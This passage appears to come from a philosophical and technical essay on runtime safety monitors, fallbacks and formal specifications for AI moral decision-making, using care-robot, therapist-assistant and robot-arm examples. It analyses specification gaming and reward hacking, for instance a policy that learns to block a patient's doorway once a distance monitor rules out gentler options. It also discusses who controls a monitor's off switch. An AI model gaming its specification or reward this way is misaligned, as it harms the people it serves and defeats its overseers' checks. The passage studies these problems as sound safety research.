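In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) gives the example of a care robot and Mr Johnson, a resident with severe cognitive impairment who is resisting essential treatment and endangering people nearby. The robot weighs the harm he might do, his autonomy and his trust, and decides on minimal sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance. This decision may well be better than any reflex. But nobody could prove that the robot weighed these things correctly, and Mr Johnson might injure someone before it finished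 deliberating.

A defender could reply that the robot can step back first and deliberate afterwards. Stepping back is then the fallback, and deliberation determines how the robot resumes. This deliberation resembles the retraining in Neural Simplex, which happens while the fallback is in control.

A firm rule, such as stopping, refusing or asking a human, is a better match for the fallback. The quick judgement is then the complicated component, as it realistically would be in a language model, and a refusal is simple enough to test thoroughly. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for autonomous weapons is an older design of this kind. According to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), it suppresses, restricts or changes lethal actions so that they stay within the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

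Deliberation can also happen beforehand, as in Hare's critical thinking, much as engineers compute a safe set before a machine starts. Yaacov similarly proposes using a deliberative model to train a faster, intuitive one. For narrow jobs such as surgical triage or drone delivery, the fast model could train on well-understood scenarios. Yaacov describes this as a conceptual blueprint, so there are no results to assess.

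Unlike a safe set, Yaacov's fast model comes with no proof. It only approximates its teacher, and may differ from it in any case outside its training. Yaacov suggests that the deliberative model could reconstruct the reasons for a fast decision afterwards. But the fast model didn't use those reasons to reach its decision, so a bad decision might still get a convincing explanation.

The argument is therefore strongest if people deliberate beforehand about the monitor's rules and use a firm, simple action as the fallback. They then rely on quick judgement only where those rules leave them a choice.

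### Would the rules cover the gravest wrongs?

The best reason to think designers can specify the gravest wrongs is that people have already listed many of them. Criminal codes and the laws of war prohibit killing, torture and theft, and people with very different moral theories agree on most of these prohibitions. A designer doesn't have to settle the hard questions of ethics to prohibit these acts.

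However, lists of prohibited acts tend to miss serious failures to act. In an earlier version of the therapist case, the assistant has one rule to protect private data and another to follow the patient's wishes. The patient says where he is going and that he will hurt himself, but doesn't ask the assistant not to intervene. His location is private data, so the assistant protects it and does nothing. A human overseer then tells the assistant that it should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the assistant adds a rule that takes priority over privacy. It gets the rule against the gravest wrong in the example only after committing it. Corrections like this would help later patients, but the argument works only if the rule is there from the start.

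Detection is more promising than it might seem because the monitor, like the morphine pump, only has to rule out listed harms. It doesn't have to determine whether an action is right, and it can err on the side of caution when a case is unclear.

How cautious a monitor can be depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors can stop for anything, because people can almost always take the stairs. The F-16's ground-collision system has to keep false alarms very rare. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out when pilots wanted help, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The designers then classed a recovery as acceptable if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A moral monitor would need a similar measurement of when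 people want it to intervene, but it isn't clear what researchers would measure for harms such as deception.

Timing is also harder when the harmful action is a message. A car approaches a wall gradually, which leaves time to brake, but a cruel or misleading answer may do harm as soon as someone reads it. The monitor therefore has to catch it before the system sends it.

### Are the remaining mistakes tolerable?

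If the list of grave wrongs is good, the remaining mistakes should be things like tactless answers, minor unfairness and small broken promises. People put up with these mistakes from one another and often repair them with an apology, so it would be odd to require an AI system never to make them.

Small mistakes can still add up. *Mechanical Conscience* criticises ethical governors for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes tracking a system's total deviation over its whole course of behaviour. Suppose a shopping assistant slightly favours its operator's products, which costs each customer $5. No single answer is a grave wrong, but a million such answers cost customers $5 million. Every copy of the assistant runs the same policy, so the errors don't cancel out as the mistakes of a million different shop assistants might.

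A monitor that kept a running total could stop this, but only if it could measure the bias in each answer. Reversibility also depends on detection, because the operator can refund the $5 only if somebody notices it is missing.

### What a monitor does to the number of errors

To see which of these problems matters most, suppose a heuristic makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. Of the wrong decisions, 120 violate the specified property and 80 are wrong in ways the specification doesn't cover. Assume that whenever the monitor catches a wrong decision, the fallback replaces it with an acceptable one.

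| Monitor | Specified errors it misses | Errors outside the specification | Right decisions wrongly replaced | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 | 80 | 0 | 200 |
| Catches 95% of specified errors | 6 | 80 | 0 | 86 |
| Catches all specified errors | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Catches 95%, and the specification covers 90% of errors | 9 | 20 | 0 | 29 |
| Catches 95%, with false alarms | 6 | 80 | 49 | 135 |

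Making the monitor perfect removes only six more errors. Extending the specification from 60% to 90% of the errors removes 57 more at the same detection rate. Halving the heuristic's errors of each kind would also help more than perfecting the monitor, leaving 43 errors with the 95% monitor.

The last row assumes that the monitor also overrides 1% of the 9,800 right decisions, and that the fallback's action is wrong in half of those 98 cases. Nearly half of the monitor's interventions are then false alarms. If the monitor overrode more than about 2.3% of the right decisions, it would add more errors than it removed.

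False alarms also limit how far designers can extend the specification. Vague rules cover more wrongs but also more innocent actions. If the specification that covers 90% of errors made the monitor override 3% of right decisions, the fallback would add 147 errors, for a total of 176, compared with 135 under the narrower specification.

Counting errors equally understates the monitor's value, because its purpose is to prevent the worst ones. If each specified wrong is 100 times as bad as any other error, the total harm is 12,080 units without a monitor and 729 with the imperfect monitor in the last row, a reduction of 94%. This is the strongest case for a monitor, but it depends on the specification containing nearly all the grave wrongs. If eight of the 80 errors outside the specification were as bad as the specified wrongs, they would account for more than half of the remaining harm.

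### Is stopping morally neutral?

The 49 errors the fallback adds would mostly be failures to act, such as refusing to help someone who needed it. Philosophers have long disputed whether such failures should count as much as the harms the monitor prevents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree.

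The philosopher Warren Quinn offers the most support for a stopping rule. He argues that people's right not to be harmed by someone is much harder to override than their right to that person's help. A system that allows harm by stopping would then need less justification than one that causes the same harm by acting. Frances Kamm gives a supporting example in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could turn it towards five others. She thinks the bystander clearly must not turn it. If she is right, it makes sense for a system to refrain from acting when the harms on each side are equal.

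But Quinn thinks an unjustified failure to save someone can be as bad as an unjustified killing. He compares the two rights with the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override that right more easily than an ordinary citizen can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. So if a robot stops for no good reason while somebody drowns, the fact that it only allowed the death is no excuse.

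*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes such a robot in a small grid world. It must deliver a package across a narrow bridge, and if it moves onto a square where someone is standing, that person falls into the water. One rule requires it to wait while anyone is on the bridge, and another requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. Sometimes a person on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water. If neither rule has priority, the robot picks one at random. When it picks the waiting rule, the moral shield removes the move towards the bridge but allows the robot to stand still while the person drowns.

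A human or automated judge then tells the robot that it should have attempted the rescue, and from then on the robot gives rescue priority. Baum and colleagues find this ordering intuitively convincing. But it means the robot pushes one person into the water to save another, which Quinn's stronger right makes hard to justify. The ordering could still be right, because the person who falls in may survive if the robot goes back for them. Either way, the designers have to take a position on doing and allowing harm before they can choose the fallback.

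Stopping can also count as doing harm. Philippa Foot describes a trolley driver who can either let the trolley run over five people or steer it into one. On her account, the driver chooses between killing five and killing one, even if killing the five requires no new action. A self-driving car is in the driver's position, because if its fallback freezes the steering, people may die from what the car was already doing.

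A fallback that removes help may also count as killing. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposes that withdrawing aid is killing if the aid was complete and would have continued to work by itself, and letting die if it still needed contributions from the person giving it. Suppose a medical robot is pressing a dressing against a wound when its monitor orders it to stop. On this proposal, the robot lets the patient die. If its reset procedure instead opens a clamp that was already holding the artery shut, the robot kills the patient, though an engineer might describe both actions as returning to the default position.

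Earlier mistakes also make it harder to classify stopping as doing or allowing harm. A robot might give the wrong drug and then stop before giving the antidote, allowing its own earlier action to become fatal. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) reports an argument by Hanna that promising ways of distinguishing this from either doing harm or merely allowing harm seem to make it equivalent to the other.

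Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can usually stop somewhere safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so its fallback may have to be flying in a safe circle. Similarly, doing nothing isn't morally safe in some jobs. A chatbot that answers trivia questions can refuse any of them with almost no harm. A robot lifeguard can't refuse rescues, so its fallback has to be able to rescue people, which makes it much harder to verify than a refusal. The premise that the fallback avoids grave wrongs is plausible for the chatbot but has very little support for the lifeguard.

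### Should the monitor always have priority?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick describes rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do", a phrase that the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) takes as the core of his view. A side constraint rules out an action however much good it would do. A monitor with strict priority has the same structure, because it removes actions before the policy compares their benefits. It also restricts only its own system's actions. A monitor against killing would stop a robot from killing one innocent person, even to prevent other people from killing five. Rawling explains in *Deontology* that a consequentialist might require the robot to kill the one.

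Designers who accept absolute side constraints have a reason to give the monitor strict priority, but many philosophers who believe in constraints don't think they are absolute. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast traditional Catholic teaching, under which one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, with the view that avoiding a catastrophe can override a constraint. Rawling calls constraints that can be overridden in this way threshold constraints. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick for inferring, without justification, that because rights constrain us to some extent, they do so entirely. Yaacov thinks that refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million is outside the bounds of morality.

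A monitor for a threshold constraint has to allow a prohibited action when enough is at stake, so it needs an estimate of the stakes. If the heuristic supplies that estimate, its errors can disable the monitor. Suppose a real catastrophe that justifies breaking the rule occurs once in a million decisions, and the heuristic wrongly reports one once in every 10,000 decisions. In a million decisions, the monitor would make about 101 exceptions, of which 100 would be mistakes. The exceptions are worthwhile only if failing to prevent the catastrophe is more than 100 times as bad as breaking the rule without good reason.

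This gives people who believe in thresholds a reason to support strict priority anyway, at least for ordinary emergencies. The reason is weaker for very large catastrophes, since a million deaths are far more than 100 times as bad as one. Designers could reduce the conflict by letting only a trusted human authorise exceptions, if there is time to ask one.

Hobbs and colleagues list the F-16 system's requirements in order of precedence as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", and report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The system mustn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Putting "do no harm" above "prevent collisions" resembles the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. But the pilot's power to interrupt the system is a poor model for a moral monitor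 if the primary controller is an unverified heuristic, because someone other than that controller would have to hold the off switch.

### Is a permitted action done for good reasons?

A monitor that lets an action through has detected no violation of its rules, but there may still be no good reason for the action. Baum and colleagues call an action *justifiable* if the moral reasons that really apply support it, and *justified* if the reasons the agent has support it. A monitor can permit an action that is neither justifiable nor justified.

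In another of the therapist cases, the assistant decides to call for help, and the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. If calling an emergency service ends the session, and training rewarded the assistant for short sessions, it might call to end the session rather than to help the patient. The patient gets help either way, and the Guard's check can't distinguish between the two reasons.

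Even someone who cares only about results has reason to worry about this, because the reasons behind a decision are evidence about what the system will do when circumstances change. The same assistant might call an ambulance for a talkative patient who is in no danger, or fail to call one if a software update made emergency calls take longer. Jahn and colleagues treat an AI system only *as if* it were a moral agent, so the point doesn't depend on whether it has real motives.

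*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) requires more than permissible actions. The system must have a comprehensive set of moral reasons with plausible priorities, and the obligations that follow from them must consistently guide its behaviour. A policy with a moral shield might meet this standard when the shield's rules leave only one acceptable action, but when they leave several, the policy still chooses the one it expects to earn the most reward.

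### What the heuristic still has to show

A monitor and a fallback can justify letting a heuristic act with less evidence than it would otherwise need, provided that the list of grave wrongs is nearly complete and the fallback is acceptable in that job. The heuristic still needs some evidence behind it. Similarly, a pharmacist's check for lethal doses is a reason to trust a junior doctor sooner, but we also require the doctor to have passed exams and treated patients under supervision.

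To be worth using, the heuristic must first do better than the fallback would on its own. In the numerical example, the fallback is wrong in half the cases where it replaces a right decision. If that held for all 9,800 right decisions, always using the fallback would cause about 4,900 errors, so the heuristic is clearly worth using. The heuristic's advantage could be much smaller for a chatbot whose refusals do little harm.

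Developers also need to know how often the decisions that pass the monitor are wrong. If reviewers checked a random sample of 300, which would take a small team a few days, and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these decisions were wrong. The reviewers would have to agree on what counts as wrong, and they should check whether the errors mostly affect the same people. They should also choose cases like those the system will face, since a heuristic that does well with familiar requests may do badly with unusual ones.

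The small sample is enough only on the assumption that the remaining errors are tolerable. If the heuristic led to an unlisted grave wrong once in every 10,000 decisions, a review of 300 decisions would have about a 3% chance of including one.

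## What breaks when the safety property cannot be formally specified?

A care robot brings an elderly patient her tablets and reminds her to take them. Its designers want it never to distress her, but they can't write this as a condition that a monitor could check. There are five possible reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The words may be vague or evaluative, the rule may have more exceptions than anyone can list, sensors may be unable to detect the relevant facts, people may disagree about what the patient is owed, and the harm may come later than the model can predict.

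"Distress" is vague because no exact point separates it from mild irritation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the same point about "harm", since people disagree about whether some cases count. Designers can handle this kind of vagueness by drawing a line on the cautious side, as a speed limit does for "too fast". Words such as "dignity" and "consent" are harder to specify because applying them takes moral judgement. Undressing a patient to wash her can be respectful or humiliating, and no scale measures the difference. Whether a nod from a patient with dementia is consent depends on what she understands.

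Exceptions make a rule hard to specify even when every word in it is clear. The robot should stay away when the patient asks to be alone, unless she has fallen. If she has fallen but asks it not to lift her, it should leave her on the floor until a nurse arrives, unless she is in immediate danger there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions to moral principles are common and that exceptions to those exceptions are not unusual. The logic behind the normative supervisor can represent such a chain, but a person has to write out every exception.

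### Could anyone finish the list of exceptions?

Moral particularists doubt that morality consists of principles. Their leading defender, Jonathan Dancy, holds that moral thought doesn't depend on having principles. His main argument, summarised in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, appeals to *holism* about reasons, the view that a fact that supports an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or may count against the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way.

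Suppose the patient asks the robot to play a recording of her late husband, and she cries when she hears it. Her tears might be a reason to stop, or they might be part of why she asked for the recording. If Dancy is right, designers can't give "makes her cry" a fixed plus or minus sign in a formula.

In 1930, W. D. Ross took the more moderate view that some features, such as being an act of gratitude, always count in an action's favour, though other duties may outweigh them. If he is right, designers could list the relevant features and would need judgement only to weigh them against each other. Some of Dancy's critics also argue that certain features, such as causing an animal to suffer, always count against an action.

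Even if particularism is true, it doesn't rule out a constraint set. Philosophers on both sides of the debate usually accept *supervenience*, the claim that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. In theory, then, a table could pair every possible situation with a verdict. Both sides agree that this table wouldn't be a moral principle, because it would be an enormous list that explains nothing, but a monitor needs only the verdicts. In practice, nobody can write the table, and one version of particularism implies that no finite set of principles could explain all its entries.

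Dancy doesn't think this makes people unpredictable. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* quotes his reply that we can mostly rely on people to do what is right in the circumstances without principles to tell them what that is. This is a fair reason to trust an experienced nurse, but not an unverified policy, because nobody has established that the policy responds correctly to the circumstances.

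### Hidden facts, rival rules and late harms

A robot's sensors can produce only finitely many readings, so a finite table could give a verdict for each one, but different situations can produce the same reading. A raised voice and a fast pulse may mean that the patient is afraid or that she is enjoying an argument. An exact definition of distress wouldn't help a robot that couldn't detect it. The shields for partially observable environments allow an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. If almost any reading could be consistent with fear, such a shield would block almost every action.

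Disagreement is a different problem, because each side may have an exact rule. The patient wants the robot to leave when she asks. Her daughter wants it to stay until she has taken her tablets, and the night nurse wants it to look in every two hours. Making these rules more precise doesn't reconcile them. A hospital can still write a specification by choosing one, but a proof may then guarantee that the robot follows a rule the patient never accepted. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally decide which risks a specification allows.

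Some harms also take longer to appear than any prediction covers. Suppose the robot's model predicts ten seconds ahead. It would show no harm from any single reminder, but after six months of reminders, the patient may have stopped remembering anything for herself, or her daughter may visit less because the robot is there.

Extending the prediction weakens the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe for n steps in that model is safe in reality with probability at least

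(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

### What each component loses

Hobbs and colleagues could write the required separation of two aircraft as a formula. The care robot's designers have no such formula for distress, so they can't define a constraint set or the safe set that depends on it. Even if the monitor predicted the robot's next state perfectly, it would have no boundary to compare that state with, and so no point at which to switch.

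Engineers can't verify the fallback, because they have no criterion for it to meet. Even stopping may be the wrong fallback, since a robot that stops beside a frightened patient's bed may frighten her more. The induction proof can't begin either, because it first assumes that the system starts in the safe set, which no one can formally define.

Without a formal safety property, engineers can still prove that the monitor runs on time, that the policy can't overwrite the monitor's memory, and that a stop command reaches the brakes. They can therefore build a fallback that works whenever something triggers it, even though they have no formal rule for when that should happen.

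Designers can restore the missing parts with a *proxy specification*, a formal condition used in place of the property they couldn't formalise. Suppose staff notice that patients are often upset when the robot comes close, so the designers require it to stay at least 1.5 metres away. If it approaches a seated patient at speed v and can brake at rate a, it is in the safe set when its distance d satisfies

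d − v²/(2a) ≥ 1.5.

At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs half a metre to stop, so the fallback must take over by the time the robot is 2 metres from the patient. The designers now have a constraint set, a safe set, a switching boundary, a criterion for the fallback and a theorem. The theorem is that the robot never drives within 1.5 metres of a seated patient, but it does not cover distress. It also holds only while she stays seated, because she can walk up to a robot that isn't moving.

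| | Patient is not distressed | Patient is distressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot keeps its distance | It reminds her once from 2 metres away and leaves | It blocks the doorway from 1.6 metres away and repeats the reminder until she gives in |
| Robot comes closer | It hands her the glass of water she asked for | It rolls up to her bed while she is asleep |

The monitor stops the robot from rolling up to the bed, which is a benefit. But it also stops the robot from handing her the water, and it allows the scene in the doorway.

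### Why training may favour the doorway

Suppose the policy earns a reward whenever the patient takes her tablets, and it has three ways to remind her. If it comes within 0.6 metres and speaks quietly, she takes them 90% of the time and is distressed 5% of the time. If it asks once from 2 metres away, the figures are 60% and 2%. If it blocks the doorway, they are 85% and 40%.

Without a monitor, the policy learns to come close and speak quietly. The monitor rules that out, so the policy learns to block the doorway, the next most rewarding behaviour. The patient is now distressed eight times as often, even though the monitor has worked perfectly.

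Searching through more policies makes training more likely to select one that keeps its distance but distresses patients. Suppose one in 20 of the policies that keep their distance distresses patients, and these distressing policies also get patients to take the most tablets. If training compares 100 randomly chosen policies that keep their distance and selects the one with the highest reward, the chance that it selects a distressing one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, compared with 5% for a single policy chosen at random.

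Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so when a system optimises for the proxy. The distance rule is a limit rather than a target, because the robot earns no reward for staying further away than required. The pressure comes from the reward for the tablets, which favours any permitted behaviour that works. The drift isn't inevitable. If distressed patients refused their tablets, the same reward would favour gentleness. A policy that has stopped learning also doesn't drift.

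Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system satisfies the letter of its specification but defeats the purpose, and *reward hacking* when it exploits a flaw in how it earns reward. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) examines the problem in AI agents that write software. It distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people intend and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the real world and the model used for checking. In some of the cases it catalogues, reward hacking exploited such a gap. It labels separately the cases in which a check accepted faulty work but nobody established reward hacking, which is useful because a bad result passing a check doesn't show that training favoured it.

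*The Specification Trap* (2025) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on six families of frontier models, in which safe behaviour occupied only narrow regions of the reward landscape. The paper treats this as consistent with its argument that optimisation can escape the region a fixed specification marks out. None of this evidence comes from a robot trained behind a distance monitor. It makes the drift plausible but doesn't show how often it would happen.

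### How far can formal guarantees reach?

Dalrymple and colleagues are much more hopeful about formal guarantees for advanced AI. Their approach combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the AI system meets the specification in that model. They also recommend monitoring whether the world still fits the model, with a trusted backup in case it doesn't.

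"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the 1.5-metre rule, are at level 3. One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The paper cites proposals for defining harm formally but doesn't work out a definition for the robot.

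The computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and colleagues argued in 2022 that engineers should specify the whole system when they can't specify its parts. Nobody can define a correct pedestrian detector in terms of pixels, but engineers can define a collision between a car and a person. They can then try to prove that the car avoids collisions, even though they haven't fully specified the detector. This is a good answer for cars, but it doesn't help the care robot, because nobody can define the property that the whole robot should satisfy.

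In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to models and not to the world, that the most serious threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also expects AI to become a decisive help only when it is too late, and doubts that anyone could easily check that a proof describes the machine in front of them. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions.

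The dispute is clearest over machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson thinks scientists would have to simulate a new virus's effects on a whole human body for years to prove that it is harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee needs a model that errs on the safe side, not an exact one. For example, scientists could reject the sequence if any protein made by the virus might help it enter a human cell, though this would also reject some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, doubts that science can support such guarantees. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he likens the requirements of one set of proposals to a thousand years of progress in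 microbiology.

Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, suggests instead that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences, and that the proof establish only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more achievable, but the list is a proxy specification, and whether everything on it is harmless depends on the board's judgment.

Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson attributes too strong a claim to his opponents, since a specification can limit the probability of harm without having to rule it out. The objection is fair and resolves the complaint that certainty is impossible, but limiting the probability of distress still requires defining distress.

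Ammann also argues that designers don't need a complete notion of safety, because in Black-Box Simplex the monitor only has to check that the system can recover. But recovering means returning to a safe state, so designers still have to define which states are safe.

Ammann agrees with the critics about chatbots. She doesn't consider the approach promising for them, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally, and recommends it for power grids and supply chains instead. This frustrates Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but argue that it is important because present and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Many quick moral judgements concern what to say to people, so they fall in the domain that Ammann excludes.

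*Epistemic Traps* (2026) adds that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the model is fundamentally wrong. It proposes a stricter definition of safety, under which a system must not settle into any of a set of unsafe behaviours over the long run. Someone would still have to decide which behaviours count as unsafe.

### Narrower aims since 2025

Recent proposals often don't require guarantees for a whole system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design, but notes that the guarantees could cover only some modules.

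Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. One of its original aims was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without one. The programme turned to tools for verifying software and hardware, with a formally verified firewall as a likely first demonstration.

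By May 2026 the *Safeguarded AI* programme had a new director, Ammann, who considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme changed its plan mainly because of the pace of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that formal specification had failed. But the new plan moved the work towards systems whose requirements are easier to write down than a care robot's.

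Dalrymple hopes that the new tools will also make reward hacking harder. A program can pass its tests and still fail on other cases, but a proof has to cover every case. Proofs therefore help close the gap between the tests and the specification, but not the gap between the specification and its purpose. For example, a valid proof of the 1.5-metre rule covers the robot in the doorway too. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. Her list of open problems still includes how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about acceptable risks.

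### The value of a partial specification

The 1.5-metre rule is a poor proxy for the aim because the robot can come closer without upsetting the patient, and can upset her from further away. Designers may do better with a condition that is necessary for the aim, such as never knocking her over. A robot that knocks her over has already failed the aim, so an accurate monitor for this condition never blocks a behaviour the designers would want. It can't do damage by removing the gentle option, as the monitor in the tablet example did, but the policy might still replace one bad behaviour with another.

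Meeting a *sufficient* condition guarantees the safety property, but can also rule out useful behaviour. For example, a robot that stays switched off will never distress anyone, but it won't bring any tablets either. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss less drastic sufficient conditions, such as giving an AI system no incentive to influence the outside world.

Designers can enforce several necessary conditions together, such as that the care robot must not knock the patient over, lock her in or give her a double dose. A monitor for these rules would prevent some of the worst things the robot could do, without any definition of distress. This supports the argument for letting a fast moral heuristic act, because that argument requires designers to specify only the gravest wrongs. The support is weaker where a grave wrong consists of words, as when a robot persuades a confused patient that her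 family has abandoned her.

People can also criticize a formal rule in advance. A nurse who reads the 1.5-metre rule can point out the problem with doorways before anyone builds the robot. Ammann counts the chance to criticize a rule early as an advantage over methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written set of principles, because it isn't entirely clear how those principles affect the model's behaviour. Even *The Specification Trap* does not claim that specification is useless.

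The main danger is that people will think the proof covers more than it does. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safety claims state the tested domain, threat, time horizon and version. For the care robot, an honest claim might be that this version of the software, in rooms it has mapped and with working sensors, does not drive within 1.5 metres of a seated patient. A patient's daughter could see from this wording that the claim does not cover how the robot behaves at 1.6 metres, and ask about it.

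## What can stand in for a formal specification, and what does it guarantee?

The care robot's designers can't define distress, but nurses can often recognise it. Several methods use this or similar judgement in place of a formula. Designers can train a monitor on labelled examples, have a language model turn a written policy into rules, set a threshold from past cases, or let a person decide. Any of these methods can be wrong, and they differ most in whether a verified safeguard still protects the patient when that happens.

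### Learning what failure looks like

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a monitor for a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Writing equations for a soft bag of sweets would be extremely hard, but anyone can label a picture of sweets on the table as a spill.

Their *latent safety filter* has three learned parts. A *world model* compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The third part estimates the value

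V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the highest V of any state the robot can reach next}.

V is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the margin for the car driving at a wall is its distance from the wall, V at 1.4 seconds is −0.21, because the car would go 0.21 units past the wall even with full braking. The safe set contains the states where V is not negative, and the fallback picks the action with the highest V. The filter learns V inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets to learn it.

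The first test of the method used a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where the true safe set could be calculated. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states where a perfect controller could do so.

In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one run, the filter detected at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, that they were bound to fall. The classifier alone detected a failure only at step 28, when they were down. The next table compares the filter with an older method that estimates the risk of each action and rejects any above a threshold.

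| Monitor | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk threshold of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk threshold of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so the drop from 18 accidents to 10 with the latent filter could be partly chance. The older method shows how much can depend on a hand-tuned threshold.

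For the real robot arm, the researchers collected 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which they spilled the sweets on purpose. They tested the filter on a policy that had learned bad habits from demonstrations with a sealed bag. That policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter. These are good results for a failure that nobody had defined, but with so few runs, the true spill rate of the filtered policy could be from about 8% to 55%.

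The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed on M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model recognised the new bags as similar but couldn't predict how they would move. In the car simulation, a gap in the data made the filter too cautious instead. When the world model was trained without any right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if escaping them required one. Designers therefore can't assume that a learned filter will become more cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

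Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can all be wrong. The filter can also prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict, so its training data must include some failures. This is a serious problem for the care robot, because researchers can't distress patients to collect data in the way that they can spill 150 bags of sweets. They could use recordings of past incidents, but these may not resemble what a new robot would do.

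### Translating ordinary language

A nurse might prefer to tell the robot, "Don't wake her unless it's urgent." A program could translate this into

G((asleep ∧ ¬urgent) → ¬speak)

and compute a shield from it. The formula is exact, but the robot still needs some way to determine whether the patient is asleep and whether the message is urgent. Nakamura and colleagues note that earlier methods for constraints given in language could handle only those that designers can express with hand-made conditions on known state variables. "Asleep" might be such a condition if the bed has a sensor. "Urgent" probably isn't.

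The translation can also be wrong. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) uses a small language model to translate spacecraft commands into a formal planning language. A grammar restricts the model's output, which guarantees that every translation is well formed. But when commands used new phrasing, only 38% of translations were exactly right, rising to 48% after training on more varied phrasing. A translation of the nurse's sentence that left out the second "not" would also be well formed, but it would require the robot to wake her.

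These figures are for commands, so they are only indirect evidence about translating safety constraints. A bad translation is also less dangerous on this spacecraft than on the care robot, because a separate shield enforces nine temporal-logic rules whatever the language model produces. A model checker has confirmed that the shield's predictions are sound.

### Rules for language-model agents

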